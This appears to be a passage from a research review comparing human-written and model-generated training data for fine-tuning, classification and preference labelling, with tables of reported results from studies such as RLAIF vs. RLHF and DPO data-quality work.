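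Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, find that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point. They measure this distance on the new task with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one version of which is

distance = average of [log P_new(answer) − log P_old(answer)]

taken over answers that the new model gives. Data close to what the model would have written anyway need only a small move.

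Training a model on its own answers doesn't always prevent losses on other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen chat models on their own correct answers and still found substantial losses. The losses were considerably smaller when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Wu and colleagues may have reached a different result because they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models still refused harmful requests, a behaviour that fine-tuning easily erodes. They didn't compare against human-written answers, so their result isn't evidence that human data is better.

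Developers can also have people supply the content and the model supply the wording. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use two copies of one model. The student gets only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also gets an expert's demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token of the student's answer. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the examples alone and 100% when given a demonstration. The teacher was 0.68 from the original model on the distance above, while a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same demonstrations was 1.26 away. The team reports that its method taught new skills better than ordinary fine-tuning and caused much less forgetting.

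### The imitation critique and reasoning traces

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models of up to 13 billion parameters fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output copied its confident, orderly style more than its ability or factual accuracy. Crowdworkers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. On benchmarks, however, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

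This was a fair warning about judging models by impression, but it isn't evidence that human answers work better, because a few thousand human answers can't make a weak base model match ChatGPT either.

Reasoning models have since made it harder to separate style from ability. Before answering, these models write a long trace in which they try an approach, check it and often start again. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin et al., 2025) tested whether experts could write equally useful traces. Volunteers, all former competitive maths problem solvers, wrote detailed solutions to 50 problems. The researchers fine-tuned the base model Qwen 2.5 32B separately on these solutions, on traces for the same problems from the reasoning model QwQ, and on solutions from an ordinary chat model. They tested the resulting models on 256 competition problems.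 "Majority" means the most common answer in 64 attempts.

| Training data | Examples | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| Experts' solutions, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Experts' solutions, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a chat model | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Chat model's solutions | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
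| QwQ's traces | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

The experts revised their solutions three times, adding a section on simple special cases and headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, but the scores did not improve. Du and colleagues suspect that the order of solving and writing matters. A person usually solves the problem first and then writes it up, often putting the conclusion before the steps that support it. A trace from QwQ shows each step as it emerges, including the ones that lead nowhere.

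The comparison slightly favours QwQ, because it belongs to the same model family as the student and wrote 512 solutions to each problem, from which the team took one with a correct answer. The comparison also used only 50 problems, so a large collection of expert solutions might still work. But QwQ's solutions didn't work better simply because a model generated them, since nearly 5,000 solutions from the chat model helped the student less than 50 of QwQ's.

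Training on just 20 of QwQ's traces brought the student to 17.1%, above the 11.7% of a specialised maths model with more than twice as many parameters. Twenty solutions can't teach much mathematics, so they probably showed the student a way of working that let it use what it had learned in pretraining. Smaller base models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, did no better than that maths model after training on the same traces. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that the base model limits performance, but here the style the student copied was itself useful. Larger collections seem to help further, since *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports steady gains from adding more DeepSeek-R1 traces, even randomly chosen ones.

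Training data that works well for a student model can also be hard for people to interpret. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared training on R1's raw traces with training on summaries or explanations of them, and on traces that a program could verify. The raw traces gave the best performance, but users rated them the hardest to interpret. Experts who write training data may therefore be wrong to aim for writing that is clear to human readers.

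### Errors, checks and hallucination

Developers now often check generated answers before training on them. In a typical example, *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), QwQ answered 1,800 economics questions, a program compared its choices with the known answers, and the team kept the 868 traces that ended correctly. This removes many mistakes, but it also removes every question that the teacher model can't answer. The student model therefore gets no solutions to the hardest half of the questions, where expert-written answers have the clearest role.

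A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a problem in which a student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two maths courses. In two of its three cases, Gemma's solution picks one more course from the remaining three when it should pick two. Both choices can be made in three ways, so it still reaches the right total of nine. The team read ten solutions with right answers and ten with wrong answers. Four of those with right answers had fundamental flaws, while six of those with wrong answers had only minor ones. These samples are tiny, but they help explain how student models could learn from solutions with wrong final answers.

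This tolerance has limits. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% to 18% when a quarter of the training solutions were full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and to 8% when all of them were. The drop to 18% removes most of the gain from using generated data, though Chandra and colleagues call it tolerable because 18% is still above the human baseline. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that requires an exact result, training on solutions with right answers led to about twice the accuracy of training on solutions with wrong ones.

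Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on factual question-and-answer pairs and varied how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more often it answered other questions falsely. A likely reason is that such training rewards the model for stating things it has no basis for. By this mechanism, an obscure fact can do the same harm whether an expert or a stronger model wrote the answer. Training a model on its own answers avoids this problem, but those answers repeat any false beliefs it already has. Wu and colleagues note that a model can also introduce hallucinations when it rephrases a human-written solution.

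### Languages and cultures that the generator knows poorly

Ma and colleagues also translated the LMSYS instructions into Japanese and had the same two models answer them. Llama 3.1 405B had been the better teacher in English, but Gemma 2 27B was better in Japanese for all five students. Students trained on Gemma's answers scored 0.6 to 1.35 points higher on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, although Gemma itself scored only about 0.3 points higher than Llama. A model that teaches well in English can therefore be a poor choice for another language, and here the gap between the teachers' own scores understated the gap between their students' scores.

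The tuned models followed Japanese instructions well in writing, role play and science, but did poorly in the humanities category, which includes Japanese history and social manners. Further pretraining on Japanese text improved the humanities results, but instruction tuning did not. The models therefore seem to have lacked the relevant knowledge, and it isn't clear that human answers would have closed the gap. The experiment also doesn't show how well requests from Japanese users would work, because all the instructions began as messages in an English-language collection with few questions about Japanese etiquette.

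Writing conventions are easier to fix. Pęzik and colleagues found that early versions of their Polish models sometimes followed English rules for e-mails instead of Polish ones. In Polish, the first line after a greeting with a comma starts with a lowercase letter, and no comma separates the closing phrase from the signature. Pretraining hadn't reliably taught the models these rules, because real Polish e-mails often break them. Fewer than 100 carefully written examples were enough to teach them. The team didn't run a matched comparison with generated e-mails, but its sample of GPT-4-style Polish broke the same rules, so training on more text from that source would probably have reinforced the mistake. Only 7% of the team's training instructions were generated, while annotators wrote or adapted about half.

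## Can generated examples replace human ones for narrow tasks?

Many language models do only one job, such as flagging abusive posts or checking claims against an article. A small model trained on generated examples of the job usually does worse than one trained on the same number of human examples, by about 2 to 40 points of F1. Chatbots usually do better with generated examples. One reason is that the tests differ. A maths answer is correct no matter who wrote it, but a sentiment classifier is scored on whether it matches the labels that particular annotators gave to text written by particular people.

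### From a label to a text

To generate labelled examples, developers usually pick a label and prompt a model to write a text that fits it, whereas human annotators start with a text and add a label. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate examples this way for ten tasks. For film reviews, they told the model that it was a critic posting on IMDb, then asked for a positive or negative review of a given genre and length. In further prompts, they asked for something more diverse than the texts so far. In a second version, they also showed the model a few real, labelled examples and told it to imitate them but not rewrite them. The training set contained only the generated texts.

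To generate data for fact checking and question answering, Ashok and May gave GPT-3.5 Turbo three human examples and a new passage, from which it wrote a claim or a question with its answer. In one of the examples, one group lights a fire with large logs and another with twigs and sawdust, and the question is which fire had more particles of wood. The researchers had to specify whether each claim should be true, because otherwise about 90% of the claims were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human datasets.

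A generated text doesn't always fit the label the developer asked for. *PromptAug* (2025), which generated examples of different kinds of conflict, found mislabelled texts whose humour or wording was ambiguous. Developers can instead label texts after generating them. In *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote monologues in which invented characters air their views of a social group, and a panel of LLM judges then decided which were hateful. In a sample of 400, the panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators 87% of the time.

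### The first comparisons

*The Parrot Dilemma* (Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues, 2023) is a later version, expanded to ten tasks, of the study that supplied Das and colleagues with their social media posts. The researchers kept a tenth of the human texts, had GPT-4 write nine new texts for each, and compared the result with a fully human set of up to 5,000. They scored classifiers by macro F1, which averages F1 across labels, giving rare and common ones equal weight.

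Classifiers trained on human data scored higher on six tasks, including condescension (0.84 against 0.73) and the intimacy of questions (0.49 against 0.41). Those trained on generated data scored higher on four, but not all of these results mean much. On whether two texts take the same side of an argument, the classifier trained on human data scored 0.35, about what it would get by giving every pair the same label. Two more of the four, 13 emotions (0.16 against 0.15) and social dimensions (0.30 against 0.26), have many labels of very unequal frequency. The researchers balanced the labels before generating examples but left the human set unbalanced, which may explain the higher scores.

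Li and colleagues' generated training sets contained no human texts and matched the human sets in size. The table gives macro F1 in per cent for classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The tasks are ordered from least to most subjective, based on pairwise comparisons by 54 crowdworkers.

| Task | Human data | Generated, no examples in prompt | Generated, human examples in prompt |
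|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relation between two entities | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Spam texts | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotion on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Emotion in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Sentiment in financial news | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
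| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Without examples in the prompt, the average deficit was 5.5 points on the first four tasks and 27.4 on the other six. Adding human examples to the prompt cut these deficits to about 4 and 11 points. On irony, unlike the other tasks, the texts generated with examples beat the human ones. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are good at this kind of creative writing, but that wouldn't explain why the same model did so badly on irony without examples.

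They conclude that generated data works less well for subjective tasks, perhaps because the model doesn't produce the full range of ways people joke or complain. The generated texts were less varied than the human ones, especially on the more subjective tasks. In most tasks, the classifiers were also more accurate when annotators agreed on a text's label.

Subjectivity may not be the whole explanation. The sarcasm headlines were labelled by source rather than by human judgement, with every headline from the satirical site The Onion counted as sarcastic and every headline from HuffPost as not. A classifier trained on real headlines can therefore learn the two sites' house styles, which generated headlines may not reproduce. The humour result is suspicious for a similar reason. Crowdworkers who labelled a sample of those texts agreed barely more than expected by chance (a Krippendorff's α of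 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), yet the classifier trained on human data scored 97%. It was probably using clues in the dataset that have little to do with whether people find a text funny. Generated texts would lack those clues, so a classifier trained on them would score lower without being any worse at recognising humour.

### Replacing human examples step by step

Ashok and May kept the number of training examples fixed and replaced a growing share of the human examples with generated ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested each model on the human part of the same dataset. These are the BLEU scores for four question-answering datasets.

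| Share generated | CoQA | FairytaleQA | QAConv | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
| 25% | 44.1 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 67.2 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 39.2 | 33.1 | 63.1 |
| 75% | 46.4 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 67.4 |
| 90% | 44.5 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 18.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 62.1 |

In every column, replacing the last tenth of the human examples reduced performance more than replacing the first nine tenths. Most of the fact-checking datasets followed the same pattern, and it held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples. The fall on CoQA may reflect many blank or garbled outputs more than a loss of skill. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, dropped from 85 to 53 on CoQA but stayed above 87 on the other three datasets.

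A finer test used 5,000 examples and averaged scores over three training runs. The ROPES score was 59.6 with no human examples, 69.5 with 125 and 68.7 with 250. The corresponding scores were 28.4, 36.9 and 38.8 for FairytaleQA, and 35.2, 37.4 and 37.2 for QAConv. The first 125 human examples added between 2 and 10 points, while the next 125 made little difference except on FairytaleQA, where they added about 2 points.

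A likely explanation is that the generated examples already teach the general skill, such as finding an answer in a passage, but not the conventions of the dataset. GPT-3.5's questions and answers were longer than the human ones and stuck more closely to the wording of the passage. Human annotators mostly asked about the beginning of the passage, while GPT-3.5's questions were spread more widely. A student model can learn these conventions from a hundred human examples, and the next thousand mostly repeat them.

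Results on unfamiliar datasets support this. Ashok and May trained models on two fact-checking datasets and tested them on a third, where the conventions of the training data were of little use. The sharp drop from replacing the last of the human data disappeared. Accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, was 71.8% with human data, 69.8% with half of it replaced, 66.4% with three quarters replaced, and 64.4% with only generated data. They didn't test 90% replacement here, but a collapse in the last tenth would have shown up as a large drop over the last quarter. The steady decline also means that conventions can't be the only advantage of human data.

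Human examples in the generator's prompt can pass on some of the same conventions, which may be why they helped in Li and colleagues' experiment. *RoSE* (2025), a study of how to choose a generator, reports that leaving out human examples lowered classifiers' F1 on human test sets by 8.45% on average.

### How many generated examples equal one human example?

To estimate an exchange rate, Ashok and May trained models on generated datasets of various sizes x and fitted the curve

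score = a₀ + a₁ log x

They then added 200 human examples to a generated set, measured the new score, and used the curve to calculate how much more generated data would give the same score. Because the curve flattens, matching even a modest gain can take a huge amount of generated data. Suppose a₁ is 2, so that doubling the generated data adds 1.4 points. If 200 human examples add 5 points to a set of 2,000 generated ones, matching that gain takes about 12 (e^(5/2)) times as much generated data, or some 22,000 more examples.

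| Dataset | Generated examples needed to match 200 human ones (median) | Per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairytaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |

The FEVER figure is low because accuracy had nearly levelled off, so more data of any kind could add little. For FairytaleQA the mean is about 282,000, far larger than any dataset Ashok and May trained on, and they treat it as a hint that generated data alone might never reach the same score. WANLI's "human" examples are partly generated, since GPT-3 drafted them and crowdworkers revised and labelled them. The rates apply only to the first 200 human examples, and the next 200 would probably be worth much less.

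The number of model-made examples needed to replace one human example is different when people wrote the texts and the model only labels them. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared training on 1,497 human-labelled tweets with training on the same number of model-labelled ones, and the human labels gave F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher. Using all 11,451 model-labelled tweets reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, so the model labels still did worse with 7.6 times as many examples. But the model labels, together with a trial of three candidate models, cost less than $0.70 in total.

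### Have stronger generators closed the gap?

Even in 2023, the gap did not depend much on which model generated the text. Li and colleagues also generated texts with GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, and Llama 2 7B, giving neither model any examples. Classifiers of emotion in tweets scored 52.2 when trained on text from GPT-2, 59.1 with Llama 2 and 58.5 with GPT-3.5, compared with 77.7 when trained on human data.

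Newer small models have not done much better. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, trained classifiers on equal amounts of human and generated text for two tasks. The first was to grade sentiment on a five-point scale, which they tested on Yelp reviews as well as the original dataset. The second was to find all the emotions in a tweet, which they scored by the overlap between predicted and correct labels.

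| Source of training texts | Sentiment | Sentiment, tested on Yelp | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 43.0 | 37.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.4 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.3 | 44.1 | 38.4 |
| Human | 58.1 | 57.1 | 59.0 |
| Human, a random third | 54.2 | 56.6 | 58.9 |

Training on a third of the human data gave better results than training on any of the full generated sets. The Yelp results make it less likely that the conventions of one dataset explain this gap, although a five-point scale adds its own convention for where "positive" ends and "very positive" begins. The generators in the table are far smaller than the strongest models of 2026, so the results don't show how well data from those models would work.

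With a larger generator and very little data, generated examples can work as well as human ones. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3 70B to write examples in 11 languages, with ten human examples in the prompt. Generated and human data worked about equally well up to about 100 training examples. Beyond that, more human data kept improving the classifier, but more generated data didn't. At 400 examples the gap was up to 5% in English and German and up to 10% in languages with fewer resources, such as Welsh and Swahili. Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar result in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*. They narrowed the gap to as little as 5% in some settings by combining human examples in the prompt with revision by a model.

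Pecher and colleagues also found that small models trained on data generated by Llama 3 70B often classified better than Llama did. This is a practical reason to use generated data even where human data would be better still. The comparison slightly favors the small models, though, because Llama was given ten human examples when it wrote the training texts but none when it acted as a classifier.

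Results for specialised tasks are mixed. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared generated and human data for classifying software requirements. Generated data scored higher by 7.8 points of F1 on security and 15.4 on defects, but lower by 7.9 on quality and 9.5 on functional requirements. The paper describes the gain on defects as a 41% improvement, so the human data must have scored only about 37, a weak baseline. The comparison also used the best of several generated sets for each task.

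PersonaHate seems to come closest to replacing human data on a subjective task. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 67,000 generated texts, and it averaged an F1 of 77.5 on four hate-speech benchmarks. Cardiff-RoBERTa, a classifier trained on 13 existing datasets, averaged 78.5. But a language model wrote one of the four benchmarks, and on the three with human posts, the classifier trained on generated texts averaged 73.7 and Cardiff-RoBERTa 77.1. The classifiers also differ in design and amount of training data, and Cardiff-RoBERTa's training data may include some of the benchmarks' posts.

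### Adding generated examples instead of substituting them

Someone who has human examples to put in a prompt can also train on them directly. Li and colleagues trained BERT on the pool they had drawn their prompt examples from, which was a tenth of the original training data. On seven of the ten tasks, BERT did better with this pool than with the generated texts modelled on it. On the sarcasm task, it scored 76.1 with about 1,900 real headlines and 63.6 with 6,000 generated ones.

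Training on human and generated texts together worked best overall, with an average macro F1 of 85.7 across the ten tasks, compared with 83.3 for the human pool alone and 81.2 for generated texts alone. More than half of the gain over the human pool came from irony, where the score rose from 67.3 to 81.2. On the other nine tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points on humour to a gain of 5.9 on emotion in tweets. Adding generated data was thus much safer than replacing human data with it, but it often made little difference.

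How much generated data helps depends on how much human data a developer already has. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) varied the number of human examples from 500 to 5,000 in an emotion task with 13 labels. Generated texts gave a small advantage up to about 1,000 examples and none at 5,000, where older oversampling methods did better. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) likewise found that generated data in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages, were most likely to help when the original classifier was weak. It also found that the same generated examples could improve one task and harm another.

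Gains can also depend on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues further trained four existing hate-speech classifiers on the generated PersonaHate data, and all four improved in average F1. Most of the improvement came from the machine-written benchmark. Cardiff-RoBERTa's overall average rose from 78.5 to 79.0, but its average on the three human benchmarks fell from 77.1 to 76.3, mainly because its score on one set of tweets dropped from 90.8 to 84.6. The team trained on the generated data in a separate round after the human data, so the classifier may have lost some of what it had learned. Mixing the two from the start might have avoided this.

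## Do preferences labelled by models give worse results than human ones?

Assistants trained on preferences labelled by models are about as good at summarising and general helpfulness as those trained on human labels, when both sets of labels cover the same pairs of responses. The best evidence for this dates from 2023, and the newer tests are small. Comparisons of whole preference datasets give mixed results, but the datasets differ in both who wrote the responses and who chose between them. Who wrote the responses seems to matter more.

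### What a wrong label does

In the reward-model loss from the first section, one response simply wins. A language model acting as labeller can instead give a probability q that response 1 is better, and the loss becomes

loss = −q log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − q) log σ(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), as before. A human choice of response 1 is the case q = 1, in which a wider gap always lowers the loss. With q = 0.6, the loss is lowest when response 1 scores 0.41 points higher, and a wider gap raises it again.

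DPO, which needs no reward model, scores a response by how much more probable the model now makes it than the starting model did:

loss = −log σ(β × [log (P_new(chosen) / P_old(chosen)) − log (P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected))])

Training therefore raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The model can move further from its starting point when the constant β is smaller.

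A reward model can still rank responses correctly when many of the labels are wrong at random. Suppose people choose response A over B 80% of the time, and a labeller reverses a quarter of those choices at random. A still wins 65% of the time, so with enough data it gets the higher score, although the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. A labeller that always picks the longer response does more damage, because if B is longer, every label favours B, no matter how many are collected.

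### The same responses with different labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compares human and model labels on the same pairs of responses. The researchers took datasets in which people had chosen between two summaries of a Reddit post, or between two replies from an assistant, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They showed the model each pair in both orders and averaged the two results. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels, used each reward model to train a separate copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS, and had people rate the outputs.

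| Task and measure | Result with AI labels | Result with human labels | Reward model's accuracy, AI labels | Reward model's accuracy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting model | 71% | 73% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the starting model | 63% | 64% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless replies | 88% | 76% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

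In direct comparisons, raters preferred the model trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Adjusted for length, the figures were 47% and 50%. The only large difference was on harmlessness, where AI labels did better. But raters judged only whether each reply was harmless, so a model that dodged more questions would also have scored well.

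The accuracy columns show how often each reward model predicted people's choices on new pairs. On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI labels was 8 points less accurate than the one trained on human labels, yet the resulting assistant was about as good. Higher accuracy also didn't mean a better assistant when Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for labelling summaries. The simpler prompt led to a more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%) but a worse assistant. Das and colleagues measured only reward model accuracy.

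Even fairly poor labels were useful. PaLM 2 XS agreed with confident human choices on only 62.7% of summary pairs, and on 56% of pairs it picked the same position after the summaries were swapped. Raters still preferred the assistant trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. Averaging the labels over both orders probably helped, because it turns much of the position bias into labels near 0.5, which have little effect on the reward model's training.

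The team also tried SHP, the Reddit dataset on which Banerjee and colleagues' models got worse. After the team corrected for length, neither human nor AI labels brought a meaningful improvement. Banerjee and colleagues mostly blame the votes, but new labels didn't help, so the Reddit comments themselves are probably part of the problem.

More recent work often measures how well models' preference labels agree with people's, without training an assistant on those labels. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports high agreement for larger open models on the same three tasks. Agreement was higher when the model scored each response separately than when it chose between two responses.

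*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) does test the effect on training, but with a different kind of machine label. A small classifier called a probe learns from a few human labels, then labels the other pairs using a language model's internal activations. The baseline model was trained on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dataset, a hundred times as many human labels as the probe needed. With identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, human judges preferred the model trained on the probe's labels to the baseline. With DPO, the probe-labelled model won 21.7% of comparisons and lost 60.9%, which the paper attributes to DPO's greater sensitivity to label noise. The DPO percentages fit a sample of 23 comparisons, or a multiple of that, so they are very uncertain.

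### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues' equal-budget study is the most detailed comparison of whole datasets. They trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B), first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO on the pairs. They measured win rates on 2,048 test prompts, using gpt-oss-20b as the judge.

The generated data came from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model playing randomly chosen personas. It wrote conversations or Reddit-style posts, then two candidate replies or summaries for each, and Qwen 3 32B chose between the two. Each pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. The study tested both kinds of data at five budgets from $100 to $1,000, and human data also at $13,000.

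With generated data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending for helpfulness and the first $100 for summaries. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness datasets, made little difference up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best result from generated data for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

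On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama reached 72% with generated data and 59% with human data. A small amount of human data even made Qwen worse:

| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

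The set-up may understate how well small human datasets can work. Every model made two passes through its data in batches of 16, so a model with $100 of human data got about 10 updates in each stage of training, while one with $100 of generated helpfulness data got more than 1,200. More passes through the human data, or starting from a model that could already hold a conversation, might have narrowed the gap.

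The human price is also a rough guess. It comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, which is different work from choosing between two responses. HelpSteer3 used three to five annotators per pair, so it may well have cost more. The team checked prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same trends.

The judge, gpt-oss-20b, is less reliable on summaries than on helpfulness. It agreed with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 84% of helpfulness comparisons (Cohen's κ = 0.44) but on only 66% of summary comparisons (κ = 0.30). The two human annotators agreed on 60% of summary comparisons (κ = 0.21). Noise like this is unlikely to explain the large gap between the datasets, though a shared bias could.

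### The same number of pairs

At these prices, about 9,800 generated helpfulness pairs cost $100, while 10,000 human pairs from HelpSteer3 cost $13,000. For Llama and Qwen, the human pairs beat the best result from generated data at any size, so they also beat a similar number of generated pairs. For Olmo, the human pairs did worse than the best generated result, but that result may have come from a larger dataset. On helpfulness, then, the main advantage of generated data was its price.

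The result was the opposite for summaries. About $200 buys 10,300 generated pairs, which were enough to produce most of the gains from generated data. Even with 12,000 human pairs, Qwen performed worse than it did with a few hundred dollars' worth of generated pairs.

The age of the responses could explain much of this difference. In most of these datasets, "human" describes only the labels.

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who chose | Result |
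|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit voters | Worse than no training |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | Models from 2022 or earlier | Crowdworkers | Between SHP and HelpSteer3 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | Mostly models from 2020 or earlier | Paid annotators | Worse than generated data |
| HelpSteer3 | 17 models popular in August 2024 | Trained annotators | Better than generated data for two of three models, at $13,000 |

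(An appendix describes Anthropic's data as used only for testing, but the main text reports results for models trained on it.)

Human data did well when the responses were recent and badly when they were old. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes the responses in Anthropic's dataset as coming from relatively weak models by 2025 standards. A modern 8-billion-parameter model may write better summaries than the systems of 2020, and if so, careful human choices between the old summaries can't make up the difference. Better responses may also explain HelpSteer3's success, which weakens the case for human labels on helpfulness. Some of the models behind HelpSteer3 were far larger than the Tülu generator, including one with 340 billion parameters. Having Qwen relabel the HelpSteer3 pairs would show whether the dataset's success came from its human labels or its responses.

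The summary comparison has another problem. Qwen's instructions for labelling the generated summaries closely resemble the judge's instructions in the final test. Both begin with the same question, list coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria, and give little weight to fluent prose or the author's tone. The human annotators had worked from different instructions years earlier, so the generated labels were more likely to match the judge's criteria.

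### Do better responses matter more than better choices?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. Better chosen responses consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Better chosen responses also helped when they kept the quality gap within each pair constant.

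They explain this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss:

P_DPO ∝ P_start × (P_chosen / P_rejected)^(1/β)

P_chosen and P_rejected are the probabilities of a response among the chosen and rejected examples. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, P_start and P_rejected cancel out, and the trained model simply imitates the chosen responses. It would then be hard for the model to produce much better responses than those.

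The formula alone doesn't show that rejected responses matter less, since a change in P_rejected can alter the ratio as much as a change in P_chosen. Pan and colleagues argue that different sets of rejected responses often differ mainly in places where chosen responses are rare. Developers also often use a smaller β, such as 0.1 in Banerjee and colleagues' study, which moves the model well beyond imitation. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula that rejected responses matter less. If their results hold in general, a wrong label does little harm when both responses are good, and even perfect labelling can't make up for two bad responses.

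The advice to use the best available responses may not hold for safety training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses from different sources. The source made almost no difference on general benchmarks. But the models were best at resisting prompts designed to defeat their safety training when they had written both responses and a reward model had chosen between them. They did worst when the chosen response came from a stronger model and the rejected one came from the model being trained.

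The likely explanation is that responses from two different models are easy to tell apart, so the model being trained can lower its loss by picking up the stronger model's style without learning what makes a reply safe. When GPT-4o supplied the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The clearest evidence is that, when a reward model always made the choice, choosing among a model's own responses gave safer results than choosing from a pool written by several models, so the difference came from the source of the responses and not the labeller.

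The paper wrongly describes UltraFeedback, the dataset behind its general-benchmark results, as human-labelled. GPT-4 supplied the labels, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) also lists the dataset as AI feedback. The finding that generated preferences match the "original human-labeled dataset" on general tasks therefore rests on a comparison among several kinds of generated data. This mistake doesn't affect the main safety experiments, which used a different dataset.

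### Mixing, routing and correcting

Simply pooling human and model-generated preference labels has brought no clear benefit so far. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of labels for summaries, and the assistant trained with it was no better than one trained with human labels alone.

Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on generated ones. Generated pairs are so cheap that even with 99% of the budget spent on human pairs, the helpfulness mixture contained about 9,900 human pairs and 12,700 generated ones. On average, almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama's summaries, all mixtures scored between 52% and 56%, below both human data alone (59%) and generated data alone (72%).

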